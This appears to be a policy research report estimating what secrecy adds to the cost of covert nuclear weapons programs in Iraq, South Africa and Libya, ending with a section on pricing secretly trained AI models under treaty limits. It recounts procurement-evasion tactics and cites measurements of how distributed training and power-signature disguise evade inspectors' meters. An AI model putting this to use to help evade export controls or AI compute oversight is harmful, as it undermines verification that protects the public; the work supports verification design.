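South Africa's program had an actual delay whose cost could be estimated. Armscor finished its first device in 1982, but did not have one that met its own standards until August 1987. It told the Institute for Science and International Security that strict secrecy had forced it to make many parts itself, so refining and rechecking the design took several years. But Armscor had also set very demanding rules for safety and reliability, and Kelley blames the lack of a usable weapon in those years on a serious safety defect in the mechanical design. An open program with the same engineers and rules might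 have had the same defect.

Even if secrecy caused the whole five-year delay, it was not very expensive. At the weapons program's budget of 10–25 million rand a year, five years cost 50–125 million rand, or 7–18 percent of Stumpf's total. That is a premium of 8–23 percent over the cost without the delay. These figures are upper limits, since the staff also built other devices during that time.

According to the National Security Archive, Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that a highly industrial country would need about eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, but five with some knowledge of American work. For a country with limited industry, the estimates were about nine and seven years. A program that avoids foreign experts for fear of leaks could therefore lose two or three years. If a program wanted their help but could not get it, the delay would be the same, but the embargo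 would have caused it, not secrecy.

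## Pricing concealment item by item

Comparing whole programs puts only a loose limit on the concealment premium, because the programs differ in so much besides secrecy. An analyst can also work from the bottom up: list everything a program bought or did only in order to hide, find the price of each item with and without hiding, and add the differences. If hiding did not reduce output, the premium is:

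Premium = sum of the differences ÷ (total cost − sum of the differences)

Suppose a covert program cost $500 million, including $10 million in commissions to middlemen, $20 million for air filters, and an extra $5 million to bury a power line instead of running it overhead. These concealment costs total $35 million. The rest of the program cost $465 million, so the premium for secrecy is about 7.5 percent.

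This method overstates the premium by counting dual-purpose items in full, such as filters that also protect workers. If an open plant would have needed three-quarters of the filters, only $5 million of their price belongs on the list, and the premium falls to 4.2 percent. The error would be far larger for an item like Iraq's duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. The method also understates the premium by missing costs that don't appear on any invoice. If fear of leaks kept out a foreign expert who could have saved the staff $30 million worth of work, the premium in the example rises to 11 percent.

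*Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) includes an account by Khidhir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist who defected, of a purchase delayed by secrecy. In the 1970s the head of IONEX, a supplier with a large Iraqi order for ion sources, came to Baghdad to ask what they were for. The physics department was too scared to see him, so he held up the order, and he later questioned Hamza at a conference in Italy. The cost of that delay would not appear on an invoice for the ion sources. Albright and O'Neill warn that Hamza's interviews contain inconsistencies, which he did not resolve.

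### What the open plants cost

The bottom-up method requires prices for plants built without concealment. The most detailed set is the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate for a program that makes about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The right-hand column adds what concealment might change.

| Item | Open cost, millions of 1992 dollars | What hiding might change |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mine | 1.5–15 | Little, since inspectors did not verify ore |
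| Mill | 8–9 | Little |
| Conversion plant | 12–14 | Builders must avoid controlled equipment |
| Fuel plant | 6–10 | Little, since a metal workshop might do |
| Reactor | 35–100 | Builders must disguise its heat |
| Reprocessing plant | 12–36 | Builders must disguise its purpose and emissions |
| Research and development | 10–30 | More work without outside experts |
| Start-up | 15–45 | Unknown |
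| First weapons | 20–65 | Little |
| Total | 120–300 | |

The high figures add up to $324 million, which the agency reports as $300 million. The estimate assumes that the state has its own uranium ore, builds openly and copies a 1955 American research reactor whose design is public. The lowest prices also assume very little radiation shielding. About 10–20 experienced engineers would direct several hundred people.

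The agency called this total unrealistically low as a forecast, because few states would build such plants openly. It can still serve as a baseline for pricing concealment, though it is less suited to pricing the effect of the embargo. A state that could not make pure enough graphite for the reactor would have to import it, and a supplier that was party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could sell it only under safeguards.

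The table also shows which items could add most to the cost of secrecy. If hiding the reactor doubled its price and changed nothing else, the whole program would cost 29–33 percent more. Doubling the price of the fuel plant would add only 3–5 percent.

The agency priced enrichment plants more roughly, at $100–500 million for centrifuges and at least $200 million for calutrons. Both figures come from its 1977 study, converted to 1992 dollars. The centrifuge price excludes research and development, which could be a large part of the cost for a state without a stolen design.

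Errors in these baseline estimates can easily exceed the cost of concealment. For a larger reactor, which would make 10–20 bombs' worth of plutonium a year, the Office of Technology Assessment cited a price of $400 million to $1 billion and added that practical difficulties might double it. Neither its 1993 background study nor its main volume on proliferation estimates the cost of concealment.

### How Iraq bought without being noticed

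According to Hamza, the chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission asked him what he needed and then divided the list among several ministries, so that nobody could trace the orders back to the commission. The chairman also avoided buying two or three related items from one company. The financial cost of splitting orders this way is some extra paperwork and the loss of any discount on a larger order.

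Iraq also bought rough magnet castings through a civilian buyer, the State Electric Establishment, and finished them at its plants at Al Radhwan and Al Amer, according to Davis and Kay. A rough casting is cheaper than a finished part, so concealment cost only the difference between the price of a finished part and the combined cost of the casting and the work done in Iraq. Davis and Kay give no prices, so the figures here are invented. If a finished core cost $400,000 abroad, and a casting cost $250,000 plus $200,000 for machining in Iraq, concealment added $50,000, or 12.5 percent. The two plants also made the separators' smaller parts, so Iraq would have needed at least some of their machine tools anyway.

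Hamza said that an agent called Mansour set up front companies across Europe to receive several million dollars' worth of technical books, journals and reports, then sent them to Baghdad as ordinary air cargo. An open program would have bought the same publications, so only Mansour's fee and the roundabout shipping count as extra costs of secrecy. Some material cost almost nothing to collect. In 1984 an Iraqi agent borrowed a student's card at the University of Wisconsin and photocopied about 300 reports on magnets, ion sources and related subjects.

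Cover projects are harder to price. In 1989–90 Iraq tried to buy a particle accelerator from Russian scientists, who were to install it in Iraq. Hamza said the Iraqis planned to ask them about accelerators and use the answers to solve problems with electromagnetic separation. If Iraq had bought the accelerator, it would have been part disguise and part working research machine, so its full price would have overstated the cost of hiding.

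### What the middlemen charged

The best prices for Iraqi front purchases come from a German criminal trial described in *H+H Metalform*, one of the Institute for Science and International Security's Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. H+H was a small German firm that made flow-forming machines, which shape the thin-walled tubes used in missiles and centrifuges. In July 1987 it agreed to sell nine of them to an Iraqi state arms manufacturer for 27 million marks, or about $15 million. The deal is good evidence about the purchasing channel because H+H later supplied the centrifuge program too, but it is weaker evidence about the price of nuclear goods because these nine machines were for an artillery rocket and grenade factory.

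The parties dealt through two middlemen, a German company called SPS and a British company called Meed International. SPS asked for 5 percent of the contract for itself and 10 percent for Meed. But an Iraqi front company controlled Meed, so most of that 10 percent would have stayed under Iraqi control. Only SPS's 5 percent, about 1.4 million marks, would clearly have gone to an outsider, and it is uncertain whether the Iraqi side ever paid it.

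The machines themselves do not seem to have been expensive. An Iraqi official told H+H that its offer was 12 million marks below its main competitor's, which implies a rival bid of about 39 million. H+H was a young firm that needed the business, and German banks had refused to lend it the money to fill the order. Iraq lent it 5.5 million marks, took a secret half share in the company, and then forgave 2.5 million of the debt. Adding the forgiven debt to H+H's price brings Iraq's cost to 29.5 million marks, still well below the rival bid.

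H+H made 7 million marks on the contract, apparently including the forgiven 2.5 million. That implies costs of about 22.5 million and a markup of 31 percent. Secrecy can account for only part of that markup, because any seller would have wanted some profit. The firm's two partners also collected about 16 million marks in commissions for arranging other companies' sales to Iraq. An analyst would need the total value of those sales to calculate the commission rate.

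Weak enforcement helps explain the modest prices, because a seller who expects little trouble has less reason to charge for taking a risk. The German export office had fewer than 100 employees for about 100,000 applications a year. H+H filed roughly 20 applications for missile-related goods, listing false civilian uses such as parts for milk separators. In the cases described at trial, the office replied that the goods needed no license. The partners faced a maximum sentence of three years, and each served less than two.

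Secret knowledge may have carried a higher markup than machines. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes "huge financial payments" to the German experts who gave Iraq centrifuge designs and advice, but gives no amounts. One of them, Karl Heinz Schaab, later pleaded guilty to treason. He paid 80,000 marks in fines and fees and served no time beyond 15 months in a Brazilian jail and a few months in a German one.

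### What Libya paid the Khan network

Libya bought much of its program as a package from A. Q. Khan, who had built Pakistan's centrifuge plant and then sold the technology abroad. US officials said in 2004 that Libya had paid at least $100 million, according to Fox News' *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment*, but a White House spokesman said they did not have a complete picture of the network's finances. Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004) reported that the package ranged from centrifuges to on-site training. It also included a warhead design. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023) reports that a Swiss family supplied centrifuge data and technical training.

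Libya received much less than it ordered. It told US investigators that it had asked for 10,000 advanced P2 centrifuges, each with about 100 different components. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N parts made in Europe Southeast Asia* reports that two sample P2s arrived from Pakistan and one lacked the coating it needed to withstand uranium gas. At the end of 2003, Libya had components and some complete centrifuges but no working enrichment plant, according to the Arms Control Association, a US nonprofit.

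Dividing Libya's $100 million payment by 10,000 centrifuges gives $10,000 each, but this is not a real unit price because the payment also covered training and a bomb design, and most of the machines never arrived. None of these accounts compares what Libya paid with ordinary prices.

The Office of Technology Assessment's plant costs allow a crude check on the network's price. If each P2 centrifuge did 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, 10,000 of them could make about 260 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, close to the 300 kilograms from the centrifuge plant that the agency priced at $100–500 million. Libya's $100 million is worth about $80 million in 1992 dollars. This suggests the network did not charge many times the normal price for the whole order. But Libya may have paid more than $100 million, or still owed money, and the agency's price covers a finished plant.

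German prosecutors alleged that Gotthard Lerch, an engineer in the network, received 55 million marks for his part in the Libyan work and kept about 25 million as profit, according to DW's *German Trial Could Shed Light on Global Nuclear Nexus*. That is a markup of 83 percent over his costs. Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N bomb* reports about the same income but says half was profit, a markup of 100 percent. By DW's figures, Lerch's costs were about 30 million marks. If an ordinary supplier would have added 10 percent to those costs, it would have charged 33 million, and Lerch's price was 67 percent higher.

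These are the prosecution's figures, and the Arms Control Association reports that the German government could not substantiate that Lerch was knowingly involved in Libya's program. The alleged markup is far above the 31 percent that H+H made in 1987. Tighter export controls after the Gulf War may explain part of the gap.

Illicit buyers also risk paying for things that turn out to be useless, and they cannot sue the seller. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya pulled out of an earlier deal with Khan because it thought his information was not worth what it had paid. Some of Libya's other spending also achieved little, for reasons that may have been unrelated to secrecy. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* reports that a uranium conversion plant arrived in portable modules in 1986 and stayed in storage until 1998.

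### Separating a secrecy markup from an embargo markup

A middleman may charge extra because the goods are illegal to export, because the buyer wants nobody to know about the program, or for both reasons. Only the extra charge for the buyer's secrecy belongs in the concealment premium. Separating them takes three prices:

Total markup ratio = (embargo price ÷ ordinary price) × (covert price ÷ embargo price)

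Here the embargo price is what an open weapons program would pay for the same goods under the same export controls. Suppose a machine ordinarily costs $1.0 million, and a smuggler charges $1.3 million to supply it to an open program, or $1.4 million if he must also hide the buyer's purpose. The total markup is 40 percent, but the secrecy markup is 7.7 percent (1.4 ÷ 1.3 = 1.077).

The embargo price is usually missing, so an analyst has to ask whether the buyer or the supplier needed the disguise. Lerch's alleged partners drew up contracts for a water purification plant in Jordan to hide the Libyan centrifuge equipment. They would have needed a cover story even if Libya had announced its program, because they were evading the export laws of the countries where they worked. Most of Lerch's markup therefore looks like a cost of the embargo. H+H's false export applications were also meant to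 get around export laws, since German officials would have refused a license for missile parts.

Uncontrolled goods give a clearer measure of the cost of secrecy. Davis and Kay write that any research laboratory could buy the materials, vacuum parts and electronics for electromagnetic separation without restriction. If Iraq paid a middleman more than the ordinary price for these goods, the extra was probably for secrecy. The orders for magnet cores and vacuum pumps in the files that inspectors seized would therefore be more useful for this estimate than centrifuge invoices.

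### Security and compartmentalization

Guards, vetting and restricted teams are a standard cost of secret work, so an official estimate of what they add to a known budget would be valuable. The United States is the obvious place to look for one. Its Joint Security Commission reviewed government secrecy in 1994, including special access programs, which add restrictions beyond ordinary classification.

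Any rate from such programs would need two corrections before an analyst could apply it to a covert nuclear program. The first adjusts for the baseline. An open weapons program would still keep its bomb designs secret, so only security spending beyond that level is a cost of hiding the program. Suppose security takes 10 percent of a special access budget and 4 percent of an ordinary classified one. A program with $90 million of other work would then cost $100 million with special access security and $93.75 million with ordinary classified security, a premium of 6.7 percent. If the open program had no security, the premium would be 11 percent.

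The other correction is harder because the two kinds of program protect different things. A state that hides a technology from its rivals can use fences, guards and well-known contractors, since it often doesn't matter if people know that a secret project exists. A state that hides the whole program may have to do without fences and spend the money on cover stories and indirect purchases. An American rate would probably overstate Iraq's spending on guards and understate its spending on disguise.

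Iraq could also enforce secrecy cheaply in ways the United States could not. Hamza said he jailed a colleague who had spoken too freely in Arabic in front of German sellers in 1987. As a result, the program lost a trained buyer, who later left it.

Wages give a rough estimate of what Iraq spent on guards and vetting. Suppose a tenth of the program's staff worked only on secrecy, at an average cost of $10,000 a year each. If total staff grew gradually to a peak of 7,000, this comes to about $17 million over nine years, or about $66 million with a peak of 27,000. Applying a 10 percent security rate to the published total of $5–10 billion would give $500 million to $1 billion. The wage estimate is more reliable for guards and vetting because most of the program's money went on plant and equipment. However, it leaves out the work that teams repeated because they could not talk to each other,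 which might have cost more than the guards.

### Disguised utilities and emissions

Published prices for disguised utilities are just as scarce. The closest available figure is a ceiling of $55 million, taken from the budget for Tarmiya's chemical buildings and power supply.

Even when an item's price is unknown, an analyst can work out how much it would have to cost to matter. If Tarmiya's underground power line was five kilometers long and the plant cost $2 billion, burying the line would have added 1 percent to the plant's cost only if it cost $4 million more per kilometer than an overhead line. For a $200 million plant, the threshold is $400,000 per kilometer. The lower figure is much more plausible, though a site with a 175-megawatt substation may have needed several cables side by side, which would have raised the cost per kilometer.

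The same test applies to the air filters. If they cost $10 million and half of that was spent only to stop particles that could reveal the plant, concealment would add 0.25 percent to the cost of a $2 billion plant and 2.6 percent to that of a $200 million one. The $55 million may already include the filters, so adding their price to it could count them twice. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a state might build a reactor underground to hide it, but gave no price for doing so.

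### The items and their prices

The table lists prices for single items, with a confidence grade for each price. A high grade means the price comes from a contract or trial record. A medium grade means it comes from a detailed estimate or a document that covers more than the item. A low grade means it rests on an allegation, a recollection, an assumption or a mixed package. The grade applies only to the price shown, so even a high grade does not mean the cost of hiding is known. An empty cell means the figure has not yet been found.

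| Item | Price without hiding | Price with hiding | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plutonium program | $120–300 million | | Office of Technology Assessment | Medium |
| Centrifuge plant, 300 kg a year | $100–500 million | | Office of Technology Assessment | Low |
| Calutron plant, 15 kg a year | At least $200 million | | Office of Technology Assessment | Low |
| Iraq's flow-forming machines | | 29.5 million marks | Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks | High |
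| Outside middleman's commission | $0 | 5 percent of the contract | Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks | Low |
| Iraq's technical books and journals | | Several million dollars | Albright and O'Neill | Low |
| Magnet castings finished in Iraq | | | | |
| Libya's package from the Khan network | | At least $100 million | Fox News | Low |
| Lerch's work for Libya | 33 million marks, if profit was 10 percent | 55 million marks | DW | Low |
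| Iraq's extra security staff | $0 | $17–66 million | Assumed staff share and pay | Low |
| Security in secret US programs | | | | |
| Tarmiya's power supply and chemical buildings | | $55 million | Albright's 1997 study of Iraq | Medium |
| Buried power line | | | | |
| Extra air filters | | | | |
| Underground construction | | | | |

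## Combining the estimates and stating the uncertainty

Many item prices for Iraq are missing, and estimates of the program's total cost differ by a factor of ten. An analyst can still combine the evidence into a range for the concealment premium, as long as readers can see which inputs come from sources and which are guesses.

### What each kind of evidence contributes

Attribution determines whether an item counts as a cost of secrecy, as with Iraq's duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. Item prices then give the size of that cost. Comparisons with other programs help estimate costs that don't appear on invoices, such as delay, and put a loose upper limit on the total. Adding or averaging the results of the three methods would be a mistake because they overlap. For example, the cost gap between Tarmiya and the wartime plant at Oak Ridge already includes whatever Iraq spent on buried cables.

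Each cost is easiest to express as a share of the program's total. If hiding accounts for a share *s* of that total, the premium is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

The next step is to mark inputs that a single mistake would push in the same direction. The estimates for disguise and extra guards are in dollars, so if the whole program cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, both would be ten times larger as shares of the total. The price of the duplicate plant has to come from the same set of prices as the total.

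An error can look confirmed when several reports repeat it from the same source. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's report on intelligence before the 2003 war, describes how daily reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from one source. Staff counts for Iraq have a similar problem. The experts whose count of 10,000 or more appears in *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* had reviewed an outline that drew partly on UN inspections, so their figure is not an independent check on the inspectors' own.

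### Inputs for Iraq

The table gives three values for each input, as a percentage of the program's total cost. "Low" means the value that produces the lowest premium.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate plant, if Iraq built it to hide the program | 4 | 7 | 15 | Sourced prices, with an assumed share for buildings in the low and central values |
| Disguise at Tarmiya | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | High value sourced, others assumed |
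| Middlemen | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Sourced commissions, assumed share of imports |
| Extra security staff | 0 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Delay and repeated work | 0 | 5 | 18 | High value from South Africa, others assumed |
| Savings from secrecy, to subtract | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assumed |

For the duplicate plant, the low value assumes a $2 billion plant and a $10 billion program, and the central value assumes $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion. Both include only the unfinished buildings. The high value uses the Yugoslav contract price for Tarmiya and Albright's $1 billion figure for enrichment. The high value for disguise is the whole $55 million budget for Tarmiya's power supply and chemical buildings as a share of the same $1 billion.

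The commission rates, 5 percent in the central case and 15 percent in the high case, come from the H+H machine deal. The table assumes that imports made up half of Iraq's spending. The high rate is a generous estimate of the cost of secrecy, since an open program under embargo would also have paid some of those commissions.

The earlier estimates of $17–66 million for security staff come to about 1–2 percent of the total in the central and high cases. The calculation excludes a staff of 27,000 in a $1 billion program because, at $10,000 a person, wages alone would have used two-thirds of the budget. The high value for delay is the most that secrecy could have added to South Africa's costs by delaying its first usable bomb. The savings are for things Iraq did without, such as air defenses at Tarmiya and a license for chemical enrichment.

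The table leaves out two possible costs of secrecy, Iraq's choice of electromagnetic separation (EMIS) and its work on several enrichment methods at once, because the evidence points to other causes for both. The calculation also assumes that hiding the program did not reduce the output Iraq planned for.

Before adding the inputs, an analyst should check for costs counted twice. The price of the duplicate plant includes its own power supply, so the line for disguise covers only Tarmiya. Tarmiya's air filters may already be in the $55 million, so they have no separate line. Guards' wages in the extra years could fall under both security and delay, but that overlap is only 1 or 2 percent of the total and hardly matters.

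### The range for Iraq

If the duplicate plant had nothing to do with hiding, the central values of the other inputs add up to 8.5 percent of the total cost (1 + 2.5 + 1 + 5 − 1), which is a premium of 9 percent over the cost without secrecy (8.5 ÷ 91.5). The premium is −3 percent with every input at its low value, because the savings would exceed the costs, and 49 percent with every input at its high value.

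It is unlikely that every input sits at the same extreme, unless they share an error. A rough way to allow for this is to add the deviations of inputs that share an error, then combine the independent groups by squaring the deviations, adding the squares and taking the square root. On the high side, disguise is 4.5 points above its central value and security is 1 point above. Both depend on the program's total cost, so together they count as 5.5. Middlemen add 5 points, delay 13 and the lack of savings 1:

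√(5.5² + 5² + 13² + 1²) = 15

Hiding would then account for 23.5 percent of the total (8.5 + 15), a premium of 31 percent. The same calculation at the low end gives 2 percent. If Iraq built the duplicate plant purely for concealment, the plant's cost belongs with the costs that depend on the total, and the whole range moves up.

| Probability that the duplicate served concealment | Central premium | Likely range | Every input at its extreme |
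|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 percent | 2–31 percent | −3 to 49 percent |
| One half | 9 or 18 percent, equally likely | 2–54 percent | −3 to 92 percent |
| 1 | 18 percent | 8–54 percent | 1–92 percent |

The evidence on Ash Sharqat favors a probability below one half, since neither purpose that the Iraq Survey Group reported was concealment.

The comparison with Oak Ridge does not narrow this range, because the top row of the table is already below the upper limit it provides. That limit, which applies to the premium without the duplicate plant, is the wage-adjusted gap of about 70 to 415 percent.

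Delay and repeated work affect the premium most. With the duplicate plant left out and the other inputs at their central values, raising delay from its low to its high value increases the premium from 4 to 27 percent. The same change for middlemen increases it from 6 to 16 percent, and for disguise from 8 to 15 percent. Adding the duplicate plant at its central price raises the premium from 9 to 18 percent. The evidence for delay is among the weakest, because the high value comes from another country and the central value is a guess. Records of how long Iraq's engineers waited for parts or repeated each other's work would improve the estimate more than a more accurate price for air filters.

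### Why a single figure would mislead

The central estimate of the premium is 18 percent if Iraq wanted the duplicate for hiding and 9 percent if it wanted it for another reason. Giving each case a probability of one half makes the average 14 percent, which describes neither case. Allison and Herzog distinguish randomness in a system from uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The uncertainty about Iraq's motive is the second kind, because its reasons in 1987 are a matter of fact. A planning document that showed them could move the probability that it wanted the duplicate for hiding close to 0 or 1.

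An unlikely but expensive item can distort the average even more. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that fear of detection made Iraq choose EMIS, and that the premium would then be 700 percent. That figure corresponds to the smallest cost gap between calutrons and centrifuges in the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates, though the gap also reflects differences in scale. The average premium rises from 14 to about 48 percent, even though there is a 95 percent chance that EMIS added nothing. Reporting the main range and describing the unlikely case separately is clearer.

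Even a careful range is probably too narrow, because people tend to be too sure of their judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 58 percent of the time. If analysts' ranges are as overconfident as those judgments, and errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to be 90 percent certain should be about twice as wide. Doubling the deviations in the top row changes the likely range from 2–31 percent to about −4 to 63 percent. The study did not test cost ranges, so this is only a guide to how much caution is reasonable.

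### Programs missing from the record

The range for Iraq might not apply to other covert programs, because researchers can study only programs that outsiders discovered or governments disclosed. If spending more on secrecy makes discovery less likely, the average premium among known programs will be lower than the average among all programs. For example, five of ten hypothetical programs might have a premium of 10 percent and the other five a premium of 50 percent. If outsiders discovered four of the first group and two of the second, the average premium would be 23 percent for the known programs and 30 percent for all ten.

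The known cases could also overstate the average cost of secrecy. A small centrifuge plant may be cheap to hide and hard to find. Suppose secrecy adds 5 percent to the cost of each of five such plants and 50 percent to the cost of each of five large, conspicuous programs. If outsiders find one small plant and four large programs, the known cases average 41 percent, against a true average of 27.5 percent. Nobody knows which kind of program goes undetected more often, so the estimate may need to be corrected up or down.

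Israel's is one known nuclear weapons program whose history is mostly missing. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, foreign intelligence agencies evaluated it extensively during the Cold War, yet researchers understand only its outlines because Israel still refuses to admit to it. The CIA missed the nuclear site at Dimona. Israel's accounts would be especially useful because its program succeeded, while the most detailed evidence on costs comes from Iraq's, which failed.

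How a program came to light also matters. Iraq's records became available because it lost a war and had to accept inspectors, and South Africa disclosed its program after dismantling its weapons. Political events may have affected the record in both cases more than the quality of concealment did, so neither case shows that a program spent too little on hiding.

### How often intelligence agencies were wrong

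Cost estimates for secret programs often rely on intelligence, so the accuracy of past intelligence assessments might show whether the cost estimates are likely to be too high or too low. The published counts disagree. Political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied US assessments of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 magazine article about this research, the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16. *Misunderestimation* (2006) covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted to develop nuclear weapons, and found overestimates much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. It was an early version of the study that Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014 as *Misestimation*.

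Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports almost the opposite. He compared the Cold War records of US, British, and East and West German intelligence, and found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He calculated that US and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European agencies were wrong half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' intentions between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80 percent of the testable ones were correct, and accuracy improved greatly between the late 1950s and the 1960s.

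Part of the disagreement probably arises because Montgomery's figure of nine is a count of countries, while Bollfrass's percentages are for estimates. An agency that judged a country correctly for years but exaggerated once could look reliable in a count of estimates and unreliable in a count of countries. The choice of cases also matters. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2013) warns that official reviews of prominent failures do not support general conclusions about how accurate intelligence is.

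These studies assessed capabilities, progress and intentions rather than budgets, so none provides a factor for correcting the $5–10 billion figure. Bollfrass found that agencies judged large and import-heavy programs less accurately. Iraq's program was both, which is a reason to widen its cost range in both directions.

US intelligence has both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's nuclear program. In November 1990, analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned how much they had missed. *Case Study* found that this discovery had a major influence on later assessments, and in 2002 most US agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The first public cost estimates date from July 1991, soon after the discovery. Officials who had recently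 underestimated Iraq may have been more willing to believe a high figure, although there is no direct evidence that they inflated it.

### What sources had to gain

Almost everyone who described Iraq's program had some reason to make it look larger or smaller.

| Source | Reason to go high | Reason to go low |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | To show that their discoveries mattered and that inspections should continue | To limit criticism of an agency that had missed the program |
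| Governments | To justify sanctions or war | To play down exports they had allowed |
| Defectors | To seem important, or to win protection | To minimize their own part |
| Former program heads | To gain credit for a major achievement | To end inspections, or to make the program look efficient |

A source's motive does not show that a figure is false. Davis and Kay had a professional interest in the inspections, but they also saw the plants. The commission on Iraq found that analysts had relied on a defector known as Curveball, who invented his story about mobile biological weapons plants. Yet the 1991 defector told the truth about a huge EMIS project, and inspectors could check his claims on site. A defector's cost figure is harder to check, especially if he never handled the accounts.

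Researchers also disagree about how far politics affects official estimates. Montgomery found that many mistaken US analyses followed existing policy. He cites US warnings about North Korea, which became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments of Iraq, and blamed scarce information and poor analysis. Estimates can also be high without political pressure. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* acknowledges that analysts sometimes gave policymakers worst-case judgments alongside or instead of their best estimates.

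A source that exaggerates a program's total cost may make the secrecy premium look smaller. If $100 million of the total went to hiding the program, secrecy added 11 percent to the other costs when the total is $1 billion, but 1 percent when it is $10 billion. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the source had a reason to exaggerate and, if so, which number it had a reason to inflate.

### Checking a published premium

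These questions can help a reader judge a premium that someone else has calculated:

1. Is the comparison with an open weapons program under the same embargo, or with something cheaper, such as a civilian plant?
2. Do both costs cover the same output, and is that output planned or achieved?
3. Is the total a record of payments, or a valuation of what inspectors found?
4. What evidence shows that the state bought each item in order to hide?
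5. Does any cost appear twice, such as delay or the wages inside an equipment price?
6. Do the sources have separate evidence, or do they repeat one estimate?
7. Who supplied the figures, and what did they stand to gain?
8. Is there a range, and which input moves it most?

For example, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Iraq spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal program. That ratio would not qualify as a secrecy premium because it would fail the second and fourth questions.

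## Applying the figures to hidden AI training

Several proposed treaties would ban or license the training of AI models above a certain size. A developer might break such a treaty by training in secret, and the concealment premium would be the extra cost of doing so. Nobody has published the accounts of a secret AI project, so there is no evidence comparable to Iraq's. However, AI researchers have modeled or measured some of the costs of hiding, and nuclear history can supply rough figures for others.

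Inspectors might miss a hidden project. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they would have to establish that nobody has a secret data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies could all help, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear, so the cost of hiding a project matters too.

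### Fixing the output and the baseline

Treaty proposals usually set their limits in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a number. The bans in those four start at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold range, so a premium estimated for one treaty may be badly wrong for another.

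An estimate of the extra cost of secrecy should compare hidden and open training runs that produce models of the same quality. The number of computing operations is a poor measure of output, because a developer that hides its training may work less efficiently and get a worse model from the same number.

In the counterfactual program, the same developer trains an equally good model in one data center, with the same access to chips and no need to hide. As in the nuclear case, this baseline leaves out the response that openly breaking the rules would provoke.

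### The transfer procedure

An analyst can carry the nuclear figures over to AI in six steps:

1. Fix the quality of the model.
2. List the ways in which hiding could raise its cost.
3. Use AI measurements wherever they exist.
4. Borrow from nuclear history for the other items, one at a time.
5. Apply each borrowed rate to the cost it grows with. A middleman's commission, for example, applies to hardware and not to salaries.
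6. Remove anything that appears in both the measured and the borrowed parts.

The table applies the second, third and fourth steps to the six channels through which concealment raises costs.

| Channel | Form in AI | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best technology | Distributed training | AI research |
| Disguise of sites | Masking what a data center is doing, or where it is | AI research for power use, nuclear history for the rest |
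| Indirect purchasing | Middlemen who buy chips | Nuclear history, checked against chip smuggling |
| Security and compartmentalization | Vetting, guards and separated teams | Nuclear history |
| Duplicate plant | A spare data center | Nuclear history, if training happens at one site |
| Delay | Waiting for parts and repeating work | Nuclear history |

### Two AI measurements that answer different questions

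Distributed training over slow connections costs about three times as much as training in one data center, according to a model in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested ways to disguise training from a power meter. The strongest disguise needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality, and 13 percent of the disguised runs were still undetected after a day.

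Rahman's figure is the cost of keeping inspectors from finding out where the chips are. The other figure is the cost of making a forbidden training run look like permitted work in a data center that inspectors know about and whose power supply they measure with their own meter. Iraq's expensive plants were undeclared, so its costs are a better guide to the cost of hiding chips than to the cost of disguising a training run.

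Multiplying the two ratios would give 5.8 (3 × 1.93), the cost ratio for a developer that both scatters its chips across small sites and disguises those sites' power use. Multiplying them makes sense only if inspectors also meter small sites, because otherwise the developer would have no need to disguise the power use there.

The two figures also differ because Rahman's ratio is for the cost of a finished model, with no estimate of the chance of getting caught, while the 93 percent is the extra computing for an attempt that usually fails. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and the meter detected 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. Waiting longer might not catch many of the others, because Kimpson and colleagues found that their test would probably never flag 25 of the 200 simulated runs. They simulated the power readings and measured the extra computing on a very small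 model, so the detection results and the 93 percent may not hold for a large data center.

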